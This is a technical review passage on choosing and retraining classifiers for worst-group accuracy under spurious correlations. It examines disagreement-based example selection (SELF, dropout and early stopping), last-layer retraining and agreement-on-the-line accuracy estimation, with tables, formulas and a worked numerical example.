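Image classifiers also tend to fail on the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measured this with a statistic that is 0 when two networks share only as many errors as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they fail on the same images. The highest value between two standard ImageNet networks was 0.793. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) attributes the agreement to the images, because some are easy for every network and others are hard for every network. Changing the architecture made little more difference than allowing random variation in the computation. Neither study measured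 agreement within groups like those in Waterbirds, but a blurred or partly hidden bird should be harder for most networks whatever the background.

Errors that candidates share with the reference don't affect selection if they lower every candidate's score equally, but they distort it when some candidates share more of them than others. For example, two models might each get 8 of the 10 waterbirds on land right and 90% of those on water. The first model's two mistakes on land are among the 8 images the reference also got wrong, while the second model's are the 2 images the reference got right. If both models still get 90% right on the four water images, the first scores 80% on the 12 waterbirds the reference misclassified and the second scores 97%, even though their true worst-group accuracies are identical.

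### Ranking checkpoints on other datasets

The most recent test of how well a score based on inferred groups follows worst-group accuracy is by Garg and colleagues. Their method stops training a network early, after one to three epochs on most datasets. It splits each class into the examples this network gets right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), then trains separate outputs for the resulting groups. To score a checkpoint, the method divides the validation examples into the groups the checkpoint assigns them to and takes the lowest group accuracy. The division therefore changes with the checkpoint, unlike in the two methods above.

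The table gives the rank correlation between this score and true worst-group accuracy across training checkpoints, where 1 means both rank the checkpoints in the same order. The other columns compare the values of the score and the true accuracy after the first split. In the last dataset, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and 95% of the eights are missing from training.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Score on validation data | True worst group on test data |
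|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The score ranked checkpoints well on three of the four datasets, but it is a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. It was 16 points too low on CelebA and 7 points too high on coloured digits. Ranking checkpoints within a training run is also an easier test than choosing between hyperparameter settings, since the score and worst-group accuracy may both rise simply because the model is improving.

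Garg and colleagues say the correlation is low on the last dataset because the first model already classifies many of the eights correctly, so the hard group no longer matches the minority. This is a milder form of the collapse that Tsirigotis and colleagues describe. Garg and colleagues point out that their method still reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy on this dataset, but standard training reached 93.9%, so there was little to gain from a selection rule.

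## Selecting examples by disagreement: dropout and early stopping compared

The methods in the previous section sort examples by whether a reference model classifies them correctly, so they need a class label for every example. Comparing two models' predictions needs no labels, so an engineer can run both models on a large pool of unlabelled images and have people label only the images on which the models disagree. If minority examples are overrepresented among these images, they make a better-balanced retraining set than the full pool.

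### The 2022 dropout study

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2022), in *Dropout Disagreement*, tried this with dropout. They trained a standard model, ran it on held-out images with and without dropout, requested class labels for the images on which the predictions disagreed, and retrained the last layer on them. LaBonte and colleagues give these results for Waterbirds, averaged over five random seeds:

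| Method | Extra group labels | Extra class labels | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 0 | 71.3% |
| M-DFR (baseline) | 0 | 599 | 89.7% |
| Dropout disagreement | 0 | 48 | 91.6% |
| DFR | 599 | 599 | 91.8% |

Dropout disagreement came within 0.2 points of DFR's worst-group accuracy while using a twelfth of the class labels and no group labels for retraining. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, which has 642 test images, 0.2 points is about one image.

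The baseline weakens the evidence that dropout finds minority groups, because it had already gained 18 of the 20 points between standard training and DFR without any group labels. The 599 held-out images are also half of the balanced Waterbirds validation set, so almost any selection from them will include plenty of minority images. The result is better evidence that 48 class labels are enough to refit a last layer.

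CelebA has no such balance, and the method seems to have done worse there. In one version of their abstract, LaBonte and colleagues report that it reached 94% of DFR's performance on Waterbirds and CelebA with up to 21 times fewer class labels. In another version, they give 95% and 7.5 times. On Waterbirds alone, the method reached 99.8% of DFR's accuracy, so if the abstract's figures are averages over the two datasets, it reached only about 88% to 90% on CelebA.

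### Selective last-layer finetuning

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues extended the idea into selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). The method gives every held-out example a score and selects the *n* examples with the highest scores:

$$D = \underset{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = n}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

Here *X* is the held-out set, *f* and *g* are the two models, and *c* measures how far apart their outputs are. For disagreement, *c* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities:

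$$c = \sum_{y} p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

where *p<sub>y</sub>* and *q<sub>y</sub>* are the probabilities that the two models give to class *y*. Suppose the converged model gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%. If the early checkpoint gives it 80%, the score is 0.04, and if the early checkpoint gives it 20%, the score is 1.15.

After someone labels the selected examples, SELF finetunes the last layer on them, sampling the classes equally. It starts from the existing weights rather than from scratch, to avoid overfitting to so few examples.

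In the dropout variant, *g* is the converged model with dropout switched on in its last layer. In the early-stop variant, *g* is an early checkpoint. LaBonte and colleagues compared both variants with choosing the *n* examples at random and with choosing those that have the highest loss under either the converged model or the early checkpoint alone. Selecting by loss requires class labels for the whole held-out set.

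The next table gives worst-group accuracies with standard deviations over three runs. The first row uses the entire held-out set with classes sampled equally, and the last column is the mean over the four datasets.

| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 77.9 |
| Random choice | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 | 79.2 |
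| Loss, converged model | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 77.6 |
| Loss, early checkpoint | 92.2 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 65.8 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 77.9 |
| Dropout disagreement | 92.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 69.9 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 3.4 | 79.2 |
| Early-stop disagreement | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 81.7 |
| DFR (uses group labels) | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 83.0 |

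Early-stop disagreement has the highest mean of the methods that retrain without group labels, and LaBonte and colleagues conclude that it performs best overall. Nearly all of its lead over dropout disagreement comes from CivilComments. On the other three datasets, early-stop disagreement averages 82.5% and dropout disagreement 82.2%. Dropout disagreement leads by 1.8 points on CelebA, which corresponds to about three of the 180 blond men in the test set.

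Early-stop disagreement lowers average accuracy by about three points on CelebA and four on CivilComments compared with standard training. DFR loses a similar amount.

### Random selection

Selecting examples by dropout disagreement does as well on average as selecting them at random. It does better on three datasets but almost 11 points worse on CivilComments. Early-stop disagreement beats random selection by 2.5 points on average but does slightly worse on CivilComments. With three runs and standard deviations as large as 6.4 points, few of these differences are clearly larger than the noise. LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is competitive on average.

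On CelebA, dropout disagreement improves on retraining with the whole held-out set by 12 points, and random selection improves on that same baseline by 6.5 points. A random subset has the same expected balance as the full set and less data, so those 6.5 points must come from something other than selecting better examples. SELF starts from the existing weights, trains for a fixed number of steps, and has a learning rate tuned on group labels, while LaBonte and colleagues did not tune last-layer retraining at all. Any of these differences, or luck, could explain the 6.5 points.

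Disagreement appears to make the outcome steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation was 6.4 points with random choice, 1.6 with dropout disagreement and 0.9 with early-stop disagreement. The number of blond men in a random sample varies a lot. Even a sample of 500 would contain only four or five on average, and a sample of 100 would often contain none. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but a useful selection signal should reduce variation between runs.

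LaBonte and colleagues use CivilComments to argue for selecting examples by disagreement rather than misclassification, because worst-group accuracy falls during training on that dataset and disagreement doesn't depend on which model is worse. Early-stop disagreement beat both loss-based methods by more than 13 points, but random selection beat those methods by even more. Sampling the classes equally already brings accuracy to about 80% on this dataset, so early-stop disagreement may have done well simply by selecting examples that did no harm.

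### Settings chosen with group labels

SELF needs no group labels for the examples it retrains on, but LaBonte and colleagues used them to choose its settings. They split each validation set in half, selected retraining examples from one half, and used the other half, with group labels, to compare settings:

| Setting | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Number of examples, *n* | 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 |
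| Learning rate | Four values for each type of data |
| Early checkpoint | 10%, 20% or 50% of training |
| Dropout rate | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |

If the search covered every combination, each disagreement method had 72 candidates and random choice had 24, because the disagreement methods also need either a checkpoint or a dropout rate. Searching more candidates with group labels gives a method more chances to find a good setting, so part of the small lead over random choice may come from the larger search.

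Choosing a checkpoint is the same problem that Just Train Twice has with its first stage, and neither SELF variant offers a rule for it. Using dropout avoids this choice but requires choosing a dropout rate, and the rates tried here are very different, since 0.5 keeps half of the units and 0.9 keeps only a tenth.

To test how much the tuning labels matter, LaBonte and colleagues kept only 1% of them, which left 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. They report that early-stop disagreement still performed well and kept more of its performance than DFR did with equally few group labels.

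So few labels are of little use for choosing settings. A random sample of 6 Waterbirds validation images has about an even chance of containing no waterbird on land, and a random sample of 99 CelebA images has a 40% chance of containing no blond men. If SELF still performs well, most settings in the search must work reasonably well, which is good news for someone with no group labels. This is a stronger argument for the method than the main results. But LaBonte and colleagues had already narrowed the search to sensible ranges, so the test doesn't show how SELF would do on a new dataset with a poorly chosen range.

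The comparison with DFR is also uneven. DFR trains its last layer on the group-labelled examples, so cutting them to 6 leaves only 6 images for training that layer. SELF uses the group-labelled examples only for tuning and can still request up to 500 class labels.

LaBonte and colleagues report saving more than 97% of the held-out set's class labels, with as few as 20 labels requested. This can't be true of every dataset separately, because the Waterbirds held-out half has only 600 images, so 20 labels are 3.3% of it and 500 would be 83%. The figure is possible if the datasets are pooled, since 500 labels on each of the four would be 2.7% of the 74,355 held-out examples. They also found that accuracy tended to rise with *n*, except on MultiNLI, where it was best at around 50, so the large savings are on the large datasets.

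### How many selected examples belong to the minority

LaBonte and colleagues counted how many of the selected examples came from the groups on which standard training does worst. On Waterbirds, these are the two minority groups; on CelebA, blond men; on CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity; and on MultiNLI, the two small groups with a negation word.

| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
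|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Loss, converged model | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Loss, early checkpoint | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |
| Share if all groups were equal | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Disagreement raises the share of these groups on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. LaBonte and colleagues corrected an error in their code between versions of the paper, and the SELF results differ slightly between those versions, so the shares and accuracies may not all come from the same runs.

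The shares predict worst-group accuracy poorly. On CelebA, blond men made up only 2% of the examples selected by early-stop disagreement, barely more than without selection, yet worst-group accuracy reached 83.9%. Selecting by the converged model's loss raised their share to a balanced 25%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.0%. On CivilComments, the method that selected the largest share of toxic comments mentioning an identity had the lowest worst-group accuracy, 62.7%.

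LaBonte and colleagues suggest that it matters which examples a method selects within each group. Selecting by high loss picks out the hardest or noisiest examples, including mislabelled ones, while selecting by disagreement picks out examples the model is uncertain about. As evidence, they report that after finetuning on high-loss examples, the model still misclassified most of them, and on MultiNLI all of them. The last layer could not fit these examples with the features it had. Yet finetuning on high-loss examples reached 72.2% on MultiNLI, above both disagreement methods and DFR, so failing to fit the selected examples evidently doesn't have to hurt performance.

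Another possible reason is that the table counts examples before SELF samples the classes equally. On CelebA, half of the examples used to train the last layer show blond people, however few are in the selection. If 100 selected images include 50 blond people, 2 of them men, blond men make up 2% of what the layer trains on. If the selection includes only 8 blond people, the same 2 men make up 12.5%. The shares in the table therefore can't rule out group balance as the explanation.

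Another experiment by LaBonte and colleagues shows how much the difference could matter. They retrained the last layer on sets of constant size with equal classes, replacing a growing part of the worst group with examples of the same class from the other group. Within each group, they drew the examples at random. For CelebA, each set had 368 images, with these results:

| Blond men in the retraining set | Their share of the set | Worst-group accuracy |
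|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 0.6% | 61.1% |
| About 12 | 3% | 72.0% |
| 23 | 6% | 78.2% |
| 46 | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| 92 | 25% | 88.7% |

Blond men make up about 6% of the blond class in the held-out data, so sampling the classes equally raises their share of the sample to 3%. The table would then imply an accuracy of about 72%, close to the 73.7% that LaBonte and colleagues got by retraining on all the held-out data. For balance alone to explain the 83.9% from early-stop disagreement, blond men would need to be about a quarter of the blond people selected. Since blond men were 2% of the selection, blond people would then be 8% of it, compared with 15% of the held-out data. This is possible, but an early network that tends to predict "not blond" should disagree with the converged one mainly on blond people, which would raise their share. Random choice, with an expected 3% blond men, also scored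 eight points above the prediction, so the finetuning procedure probably explains some of the result.

In the same experiment on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose only from 75.3% with 2.5% of the available worst-group comments to 76.1% with all of them. Once the classes are balanced, finding more toxic comments that mention an identity can improve accuracy only slightly, and a method that does this can still do harm by selecting unusual ones.

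### A proof that minority examples cause more disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, minority examples cause more disagreement than majority examples. The last layer computes a score from one core feature, one spurious feature and any number of irrelevant ones. Take an example whose true class is the positive one. The core feature has strength *c* and weight *α*, so it adds *αc* to the score. The spurious feature has strength *d* and weight *β*. It adds *βd* on a majority example, where it points to the right class, and subtracts *βd* on a minority example. All four numbers are positive. The model turns the score into a probability for the positive class by a straight line:

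$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1 + b \cdot \text{score}}{2}$$

where *b* is a positive constant.

The theorem measures disagreement by the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the positive class. Both models have the same features and give the irrelevant ones the same weight, so those cancel. Writing Δ*α* and Δ*β* for the differences between the models' weights, the disagreement is

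$$\text{majority: } \; \frac{b}{2}\,\big|c\,\Delta\alpha + d\,\Delta\beta\big| \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } \; \frac{b}{2}\,\big|c\,\Delta\alpha - d\,\Delta\beta\big|$$

LaBonte and colleagues then assume that *α* + *β* is the same in both models. Whatever weight one model takes from the spurious feature, it gives to the core feature, so Δ*α* = −Δ*β*. Substituting this gives

$$\text{majority: } \; \frac{b}{2}\,|\Delta\beta|\,|c - d| \qquad\qquad \text{minority: } \; \frac{b}{2}\,|\Delta\beta|\,(c + d)$$

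Since (*c* + *d*) − |*c* − *d*| is twice the smaller of *c* and *d*, the minority example causes more disagreement by

$$b\,\min(c, d)\,|\Delta\beta|$$

which is positive whenever the two models give the spurious feature different weights. The absolute value means that it doesn't matter which model relies on the spurious feature more.

One line of the proof has a minus sign where the general formula needs a plus. As written, that line would imply more disagreement on the majority example, the opposite of the theorem's result, but the next line is correct and the theorem holds.

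The theorem compares two examples that differ only in the direction of the spurious feature. SELF selects the examples with the highest scores from a whole dataset, where some majority images also cause a lot of disagreement because they are blurred or unusual. When the majority is a hundred times larger than the minority, a small fraction of it can fill the selection. The 2% share of blond men on CelebA is therefore compatible with the theorem.

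### What the proof needs from an early checkpoint

This result depends mostly on the assumption of a fixed sum. Without that assumption, the general formulas show that the minority example causes more disagreement exactly when Δ*α* and Δ*β* have opposite signs, meaning that one feature gains weight while the other loses it. If both gain weight, the majority example causes more disagreement.

Training may well increase the weights on both the core and the spurious feature. Fazla and Hashemi found that, on Waterbirds, the output for the background levelled off while the output for the bird was still growing, and Qiu and colleagues found that spurious weights stay large after a network has learned the core feature. If the background's weight no longer changes, Δ*β* is zero and the theorem predicts no difference between the groups.

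Real classifiers use the softmax function instead of a straight line, and this can make the result hold where it would otherwise fail. Take the score to be the log-odds of the right class, and suppose that from the early checkpoint to the converged model, the bird's contribution to the score rises from 1 to 5 and the background's from 3 to 4.

| | Early score | Converged score | Change in score | Change in probability |
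|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority image | 4 | 9 | 5 | 98.2% to 99.99% |
| Minority image | −2 | 1 | 3 | 11.9% to 73.1% |

The majority image's score changes more, as the general formulas predict when both weights grow. But its probability was already close to 100% and could hardly rise, while the minority image's probability rose by 61 points. Early-stop disagreement can therefore find minority examples even when the theorem's main assumption is false.

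LaBonte and colleagues tested one difference between the theorem and their method by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the total variation distance. Worst-group accuracy was 92.4% on Waterbirds, 81.6% on CelebA, 80.7% on CivilComments and 68.1% on MultiNLI, all within three points of the original results. So the choice of distance matters little, but this experiment doesn't test the fixed sum.

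### Random dropout does not fit the proof

The proof applies even less to dropout. At rate *p*, standard dropout sets each unit to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining units by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average output the same. This effectively changes the weights at random, including those of the irrelevant features, without keeping the sum of the core and spurious weights constant.

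When *p* = 0.5, dropout either removes a unit's contribution to the score or doubles it, with equal probability, so each contribution changes by plus or minus its own size. On a minority example, the background's contributions have the opposite sign. Since increases and decreases are equally likely, the change in the score still has exactly the same distribution as on a matching majority example. Measured by scores, dropout therefore causes no extra disagreement on the minority.

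At other rates the distributions can differ, but their variance is still the same:

$$\text{Var(change in score)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_k (w_k \phi_k)^2$$

Here *φ<sub>k</sub>* is the output of unit *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight. Because the formula squares each contribution, the result doesn't depend on which class the unit supports. Raising the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.9 triples the typical size of the change on both examples.

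So where does the increase in the minority share come from? Again, the softmax function is the likely answer. On many minority images the bird and the background pull in opposite directions and the score ends up near zero, where a small change has a large effect on the probability. The table shows what happens when dropout moves three scores by two units each:

| Image | Score | Score with dropout | Probability of the right class |
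|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, bird and background agree | 6 | 4 | 99.8% to 98.2% |
| Minority, bird and background cancel | 0 | −2 | 50% to 11.9% |
| Minority, background dominates | −6 | −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% |

Dropout disagreement is large for the image on which the features cancel, but no larger for the confidently misclassified minority image than for the ordinary majority one. A blurred majority image with a score of zero would be as likely to be selected as the minority image in the second row. Dropout disagreement therefore selects borderline images, and it finds minority groups to the extent that their images are borderline.

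This agrees with LaBonte and colleagues' reason for using dropout, that it approximates a measure of uncertainty. It also fits the shares on CelebA and CivilComments. Selecting by the converged model's loss found about twice as many worst-group examples as dropout did on CelebA, and about four times as many on CivilComments. Loss is highest on confident errors, which dropout mostly misses. The early checkpoint is more likely to find them if it was less confident or predicted another class, though on CelebA it found fewer blond men than dropout did.

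### Group balance or the particular examples

A later paper by Hill and colleagues, including two of the SELF researchers, attributes the improvement in worst-group accuracy from last-layer retraining primarily to group balance. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that balance doesn't fully explain SELF's results.

Hill and colleagues began with a different explanation based on neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point. Held-out examples don't collapse, so refitting the last layer on them might produce a fairer boundary between the classes. The measurements did not support this. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and after ten times the usual number of steps the retrained layer was still far from the boundary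 the theory predicts.

They then directly varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in each class between 0.05 and 1, separately for the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant and the classes equal in size. Last-layer retraining clearly beat standard training on all the data only when the held-out data had the higher ratio. When the held-out data had the lower ratio, retraining made the model worse.

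They also report that the worst-group accuracy of standard training correlates with that of last-layer retraining. The correlation averaged above 0.9 for Waterbirds and CivilComments, while for CelebA it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 depending on the held-out ratio. These correlations are less informative about the held-out data than the direct comparison, because each is for a fixed held-out ratio and so seems to describe how much the retrained model's accuracy depends on the original training.

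Hill and colleagues tested last-layer retraining without balancing, with three ways of balancing the classes, and with balanced groups (DFR). They did not run SELF, and they mention disagreement only as one way to improve the balance of the held-out data.

They also include automatic feature reweighting (AFR) in their explanation, but argue from its formula and from experiments in its original paper. AFR retrains the last layer on all the held-out examples and gives example *i* a weight proportional to

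$$\beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, \hat p_i)$$

where *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the original model gives to the true class, *β<sub>y<sub>i</sub></sub>* corrects for the size of the class, and *γ* sets how strongly the weights depend on the model's mistakes. With *γ* = 4, an example with a probability of 10% counts 35 times as much as one of the same class with 99%. Since minority examples tend to have low probabilities, this increases their total weight. With *γ* = 0, only the class correction remains. The argument is reasonable, but AFR also puts more weight on hard examples within each group, and the formula can't separate the two effects.

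The two papers therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. When Hill and colleagues changed the balance, they chose examples at random within each group. SELF changes the balance and also selects particular examples. Balance can therefore be the main factor in Hill and colleagues' results without determining the ranking in SELF's. Hill and colleagues allow for this possibility. A few of their combinations beat every version of standard training by more than a standard deviation, and they suggest that the specific examples may have contributed.

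Hill and colleagues make a stronger case against LaBonte and colleagues' earlier claim that last-layer retraining is a "free lunch". On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues held out 5% of the training data and used it to retrain the last layer with balanced classes, which raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% without additional data or labels. Both numbers came from networks trained by sampling rare classes more often, which Hill and colleagues show is a poor way to train a whole network on CelebA and CivilComments. Discarding examples from the larger class works better on CelebA, and retraining the last layer mostly recovers the accuracy that this method would have achieved from the start.

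A simple control for SELF would be to replace every selected image with a random one from the same group, as Liu and colleagues did for Just Train Twice. This would keep the group and class counts fixed. If early-stop disagreement kept its 83.9% on CelebA, that accuracy would be due to balance and the finetuning procedure; if accuracy fell, the specific examples would be at least partly responsible for the original figure. LaBonte and colleagues also leave open whether disagreement or misclassification would do better if both selected equally balanced sets.

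## Whether the dropout disagreement rate can rank models

SELF uses dropout to compare images within one model. To choose between models, an engineer could run each candidate on the validation set with and without dropout, count how often the predicted class changes, and keep the candidate with the lowest rate. For a model *f* and a random choice *m* of units to switch off, the rate is

$$D(f) = \Pr_{x,\,m}\big(f_m(x) \neq f(x)\big)$$

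where *f<sub>m</sub>* is the model with those units off. Computing it takes neither group labels nor class labels. The idea has some appeal, because a model that uses both the bird and the background gets conflicting evidence on minority images, and dropout might then change its predictions more often.

No one appears to have published an experiment that ranks trained models by dropout disagreement rate and checks the ranking against worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues' theorem compares two images under a fixed pair of models, so it doesn't show whether the rate can rank models. The argument for the rule relies on research about a different kind of disagreement, between separately trained networks.

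### Disagreement between separately trained networks

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same images with different random seeds, then counted how often the two copies gave different answers on new images. Two networks that are each wrong on 34% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of them. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

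| What differed between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

An engineer could therefore estimate a model's error by training it twice and comparing the copies on unlabelled images. The estimate also tracked the small changes in error from varying the network's width, depth and batch size. Kendall's rank correlation between disagreement and error was generally above 0.85, which means disagreement ordered at least 92% of model pairs correctly. The correlation fell to around 0.6, or 80% of pairs, when Jiang and colleagues looked only at models trained with data augmentation or only at those trained without it. As with the other signals, the ranking was less reliable when the candidates were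 more alike.

They also prove when the equality holds. Take all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and let *q* be the share of them that assign a given image to class 0. The procedure is calibrated if, among the images with a given *q*, a share *q* really belong to class 0. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

A share *q* of these images belong to class 0, and a random network gets them wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining 1 − *q* belong to class 1, and the network gets those wrong with probability *q*. The error rate is therefore also 2*q*(1 − *q*), so average disagreement equals average error. If calibration is imperfect, the two differ by at most the calibration error.

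The proof allows any source of randomness, so it covers dropout if the collection of models that dropout produces is calibrated. But the experiments varied only the starting weights, the order of the images and the training data. Dropout applied to one trained network is a much narrower source of variation, because every variant starts from the same learned weights.

### Calibration on average and in each group

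Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because measuring calibration on a new dataset requires class labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Calibration measured on another dataset may not carry over either. Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on images from the same source as the training data. The problem was greater on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but includes images from ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity as a caveat.

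Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theory. If *p<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the share of networks that choose class *k* for image *x*, the expected disagreement is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k p_k(x)^2\Big]$$

This estimate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. It doesn't use the true labels, so an ensemble whose models all make the same mistake gets a low estimated error. Actual error still rose almost linearly with the estimate, which supports the empirical result even if calibration doesn't explain it.

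Worst-group accuracy poses a more basic difficulty, which remains even when calibration is perfect. Suppose two classes are equally common and the background matches the correct class in 95% of images. Each network in a collection ignores the bird and, independently for each image, predicts the class that matches the background with probability 95%. The collection then assigns 95% probability to that class, which is correct 95% of the time, so the collection is perfectly calibrated.

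| Images | Average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (95%) | 5% | 9.5% |
| Minority (5%) | 95% | 9.5% |
| All | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The disagreement rate matches the error rate on average, but not within either group. The networks disagree as rarely on the images they nearly always get wrong as on those they nearly always get right. The two rates would match within each group if the networks were calibrated within each group, but checking that requires group labels.

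Even a perfect estimate of average error would rank models the same way average accuracy does, so an engineer using it would still choose model A from the first section over model B. The only benefit would be not needing class labels, which most validation sets already have.

### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from elsewhere

Disagreement could add useful information if the engineer also has unlabelled images from a source where the correlation is weaker. On images split evenly between water and land, model B's average accuracy is far above model A's, so even a rough estimate of accuracy would be enough to select B.

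Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, developed a method for estimating accuracy on such data. Earlier researchers had noticed that, for many datasets, plotting the accuracy of different models on familiar data against their accuracy on new data gives nearly a straight line, after a transformation called the probit, Φ<sup>−1</sup>, that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

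$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

Fitting *a* and *b* would normally require labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks, which can be measured without labels, follows nearly the same line. So they fit the line to the agreements and use it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy. A refined version also uses each model's agreement with the others on the new data.

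The next table shows how well a straight line fits (*R*² = 1 is a perfect fit) and the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The last column comes from treating agreement on the new data as the accuracy, which is closer to what the dropout rule does.

| New data | *R*², accuracy | *R*², agreement | Error, refined line method | Error, agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
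| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The method does much worse on the last two datasets, but the agreement line also fits poorly there, a warning sign that can be checked without labels. The method also works with checkpoints from a single training run, so someone choosing a checkpoint wouldn't have to train many networks. In that setting, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

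To choose a model, Baek and colleagues use agreement to check whether the straight line holds. If it does, they pick the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data rather than the one with the highest agreement. When the spurious correlation is strong, this rule selects model A.

The straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is also least dependable when there are spurious correlations. In an extreme case with coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels were wrong, models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on data with a weaker colour correlation. The usual positive relationship held if training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels. Early stopping therefore helped in that case by keeping average accuracy a useful guide, which is a different benefit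 from producing a better final model.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao et al., 2023) tested agreement between models on datasets with spurious correlations. For each dataset, the researchers trained 500 models with different architectures, training lengths and hyperparameters. Majority examples typically made up about 90% of the training data and half of the test data. On Waterbirds and two other datasets with a spurious correlation, the plotted points formed a curve instead of a line, and agreement between models was systematically higher than their accuracy. On three datasets with rare groups but no spurious correlation, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

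The proposed explanation is that the models all learn the same spurious feature to some degree, so they fail on the same images and agree on the wrong answer. An overestimate doesn't by itself ruin a ranking, since adding ten points to every model's estimate would leave the order unchanged. But the curve relating majority to minority accuracy makes a ranking harder to trust. Over part of its range, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy, and over the rest the two rose together.

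The problem is likely to be worse for dropout. Two networks trained from different starting weights can learn different features, while dropout variants of one network all have the features it learned. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that, for lightly finetuned large pretrained models, the line method worked only with certain sources of randomness, chiefly different random starting weights for the final layer. Dropout variants of a finished model share both those starting weights and the training that followed.

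### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the dropout rule can go wrong. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the last layer of a model has 10 units that respond to the bird and 10 that respond to the background. The bird units together add *C* to the score for the right class, in equal parts. The background units add *S* on a majority image and subtract *S* on a minority image:

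$$\text{majority score} = C + S \qquad\qquad \text{minority score} = C - S$$

The model is right when the score is positive. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the variance formula from the previous section gives

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{C^2 + S^2}{10}$$

for both kinds of image. If the score is roughly normally distributed, the probability that dropout changes the prediction is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\text{score}|}{\sqrt{(C^2+S^2)/10}}\right)$$

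where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model with *C* = 3 and *S* = 2, the minority score is 1 and its standard deviation is √1.3 = 1.14, so dropout changes 19% of the minority predictions. The table compares it with two other models when 5% of the images belong to the minority.

| Model | Minority images without dropout | Minority predictions changed | Majority predictions changed | Overall rate |
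|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 3, *S* = 2 | All right | 19% | Under 0.001% | 0.95% |
| *C* = 1, *S* = 4 | All wrong | 1.1% | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| *C* = 4, *S* = 0 | All right | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

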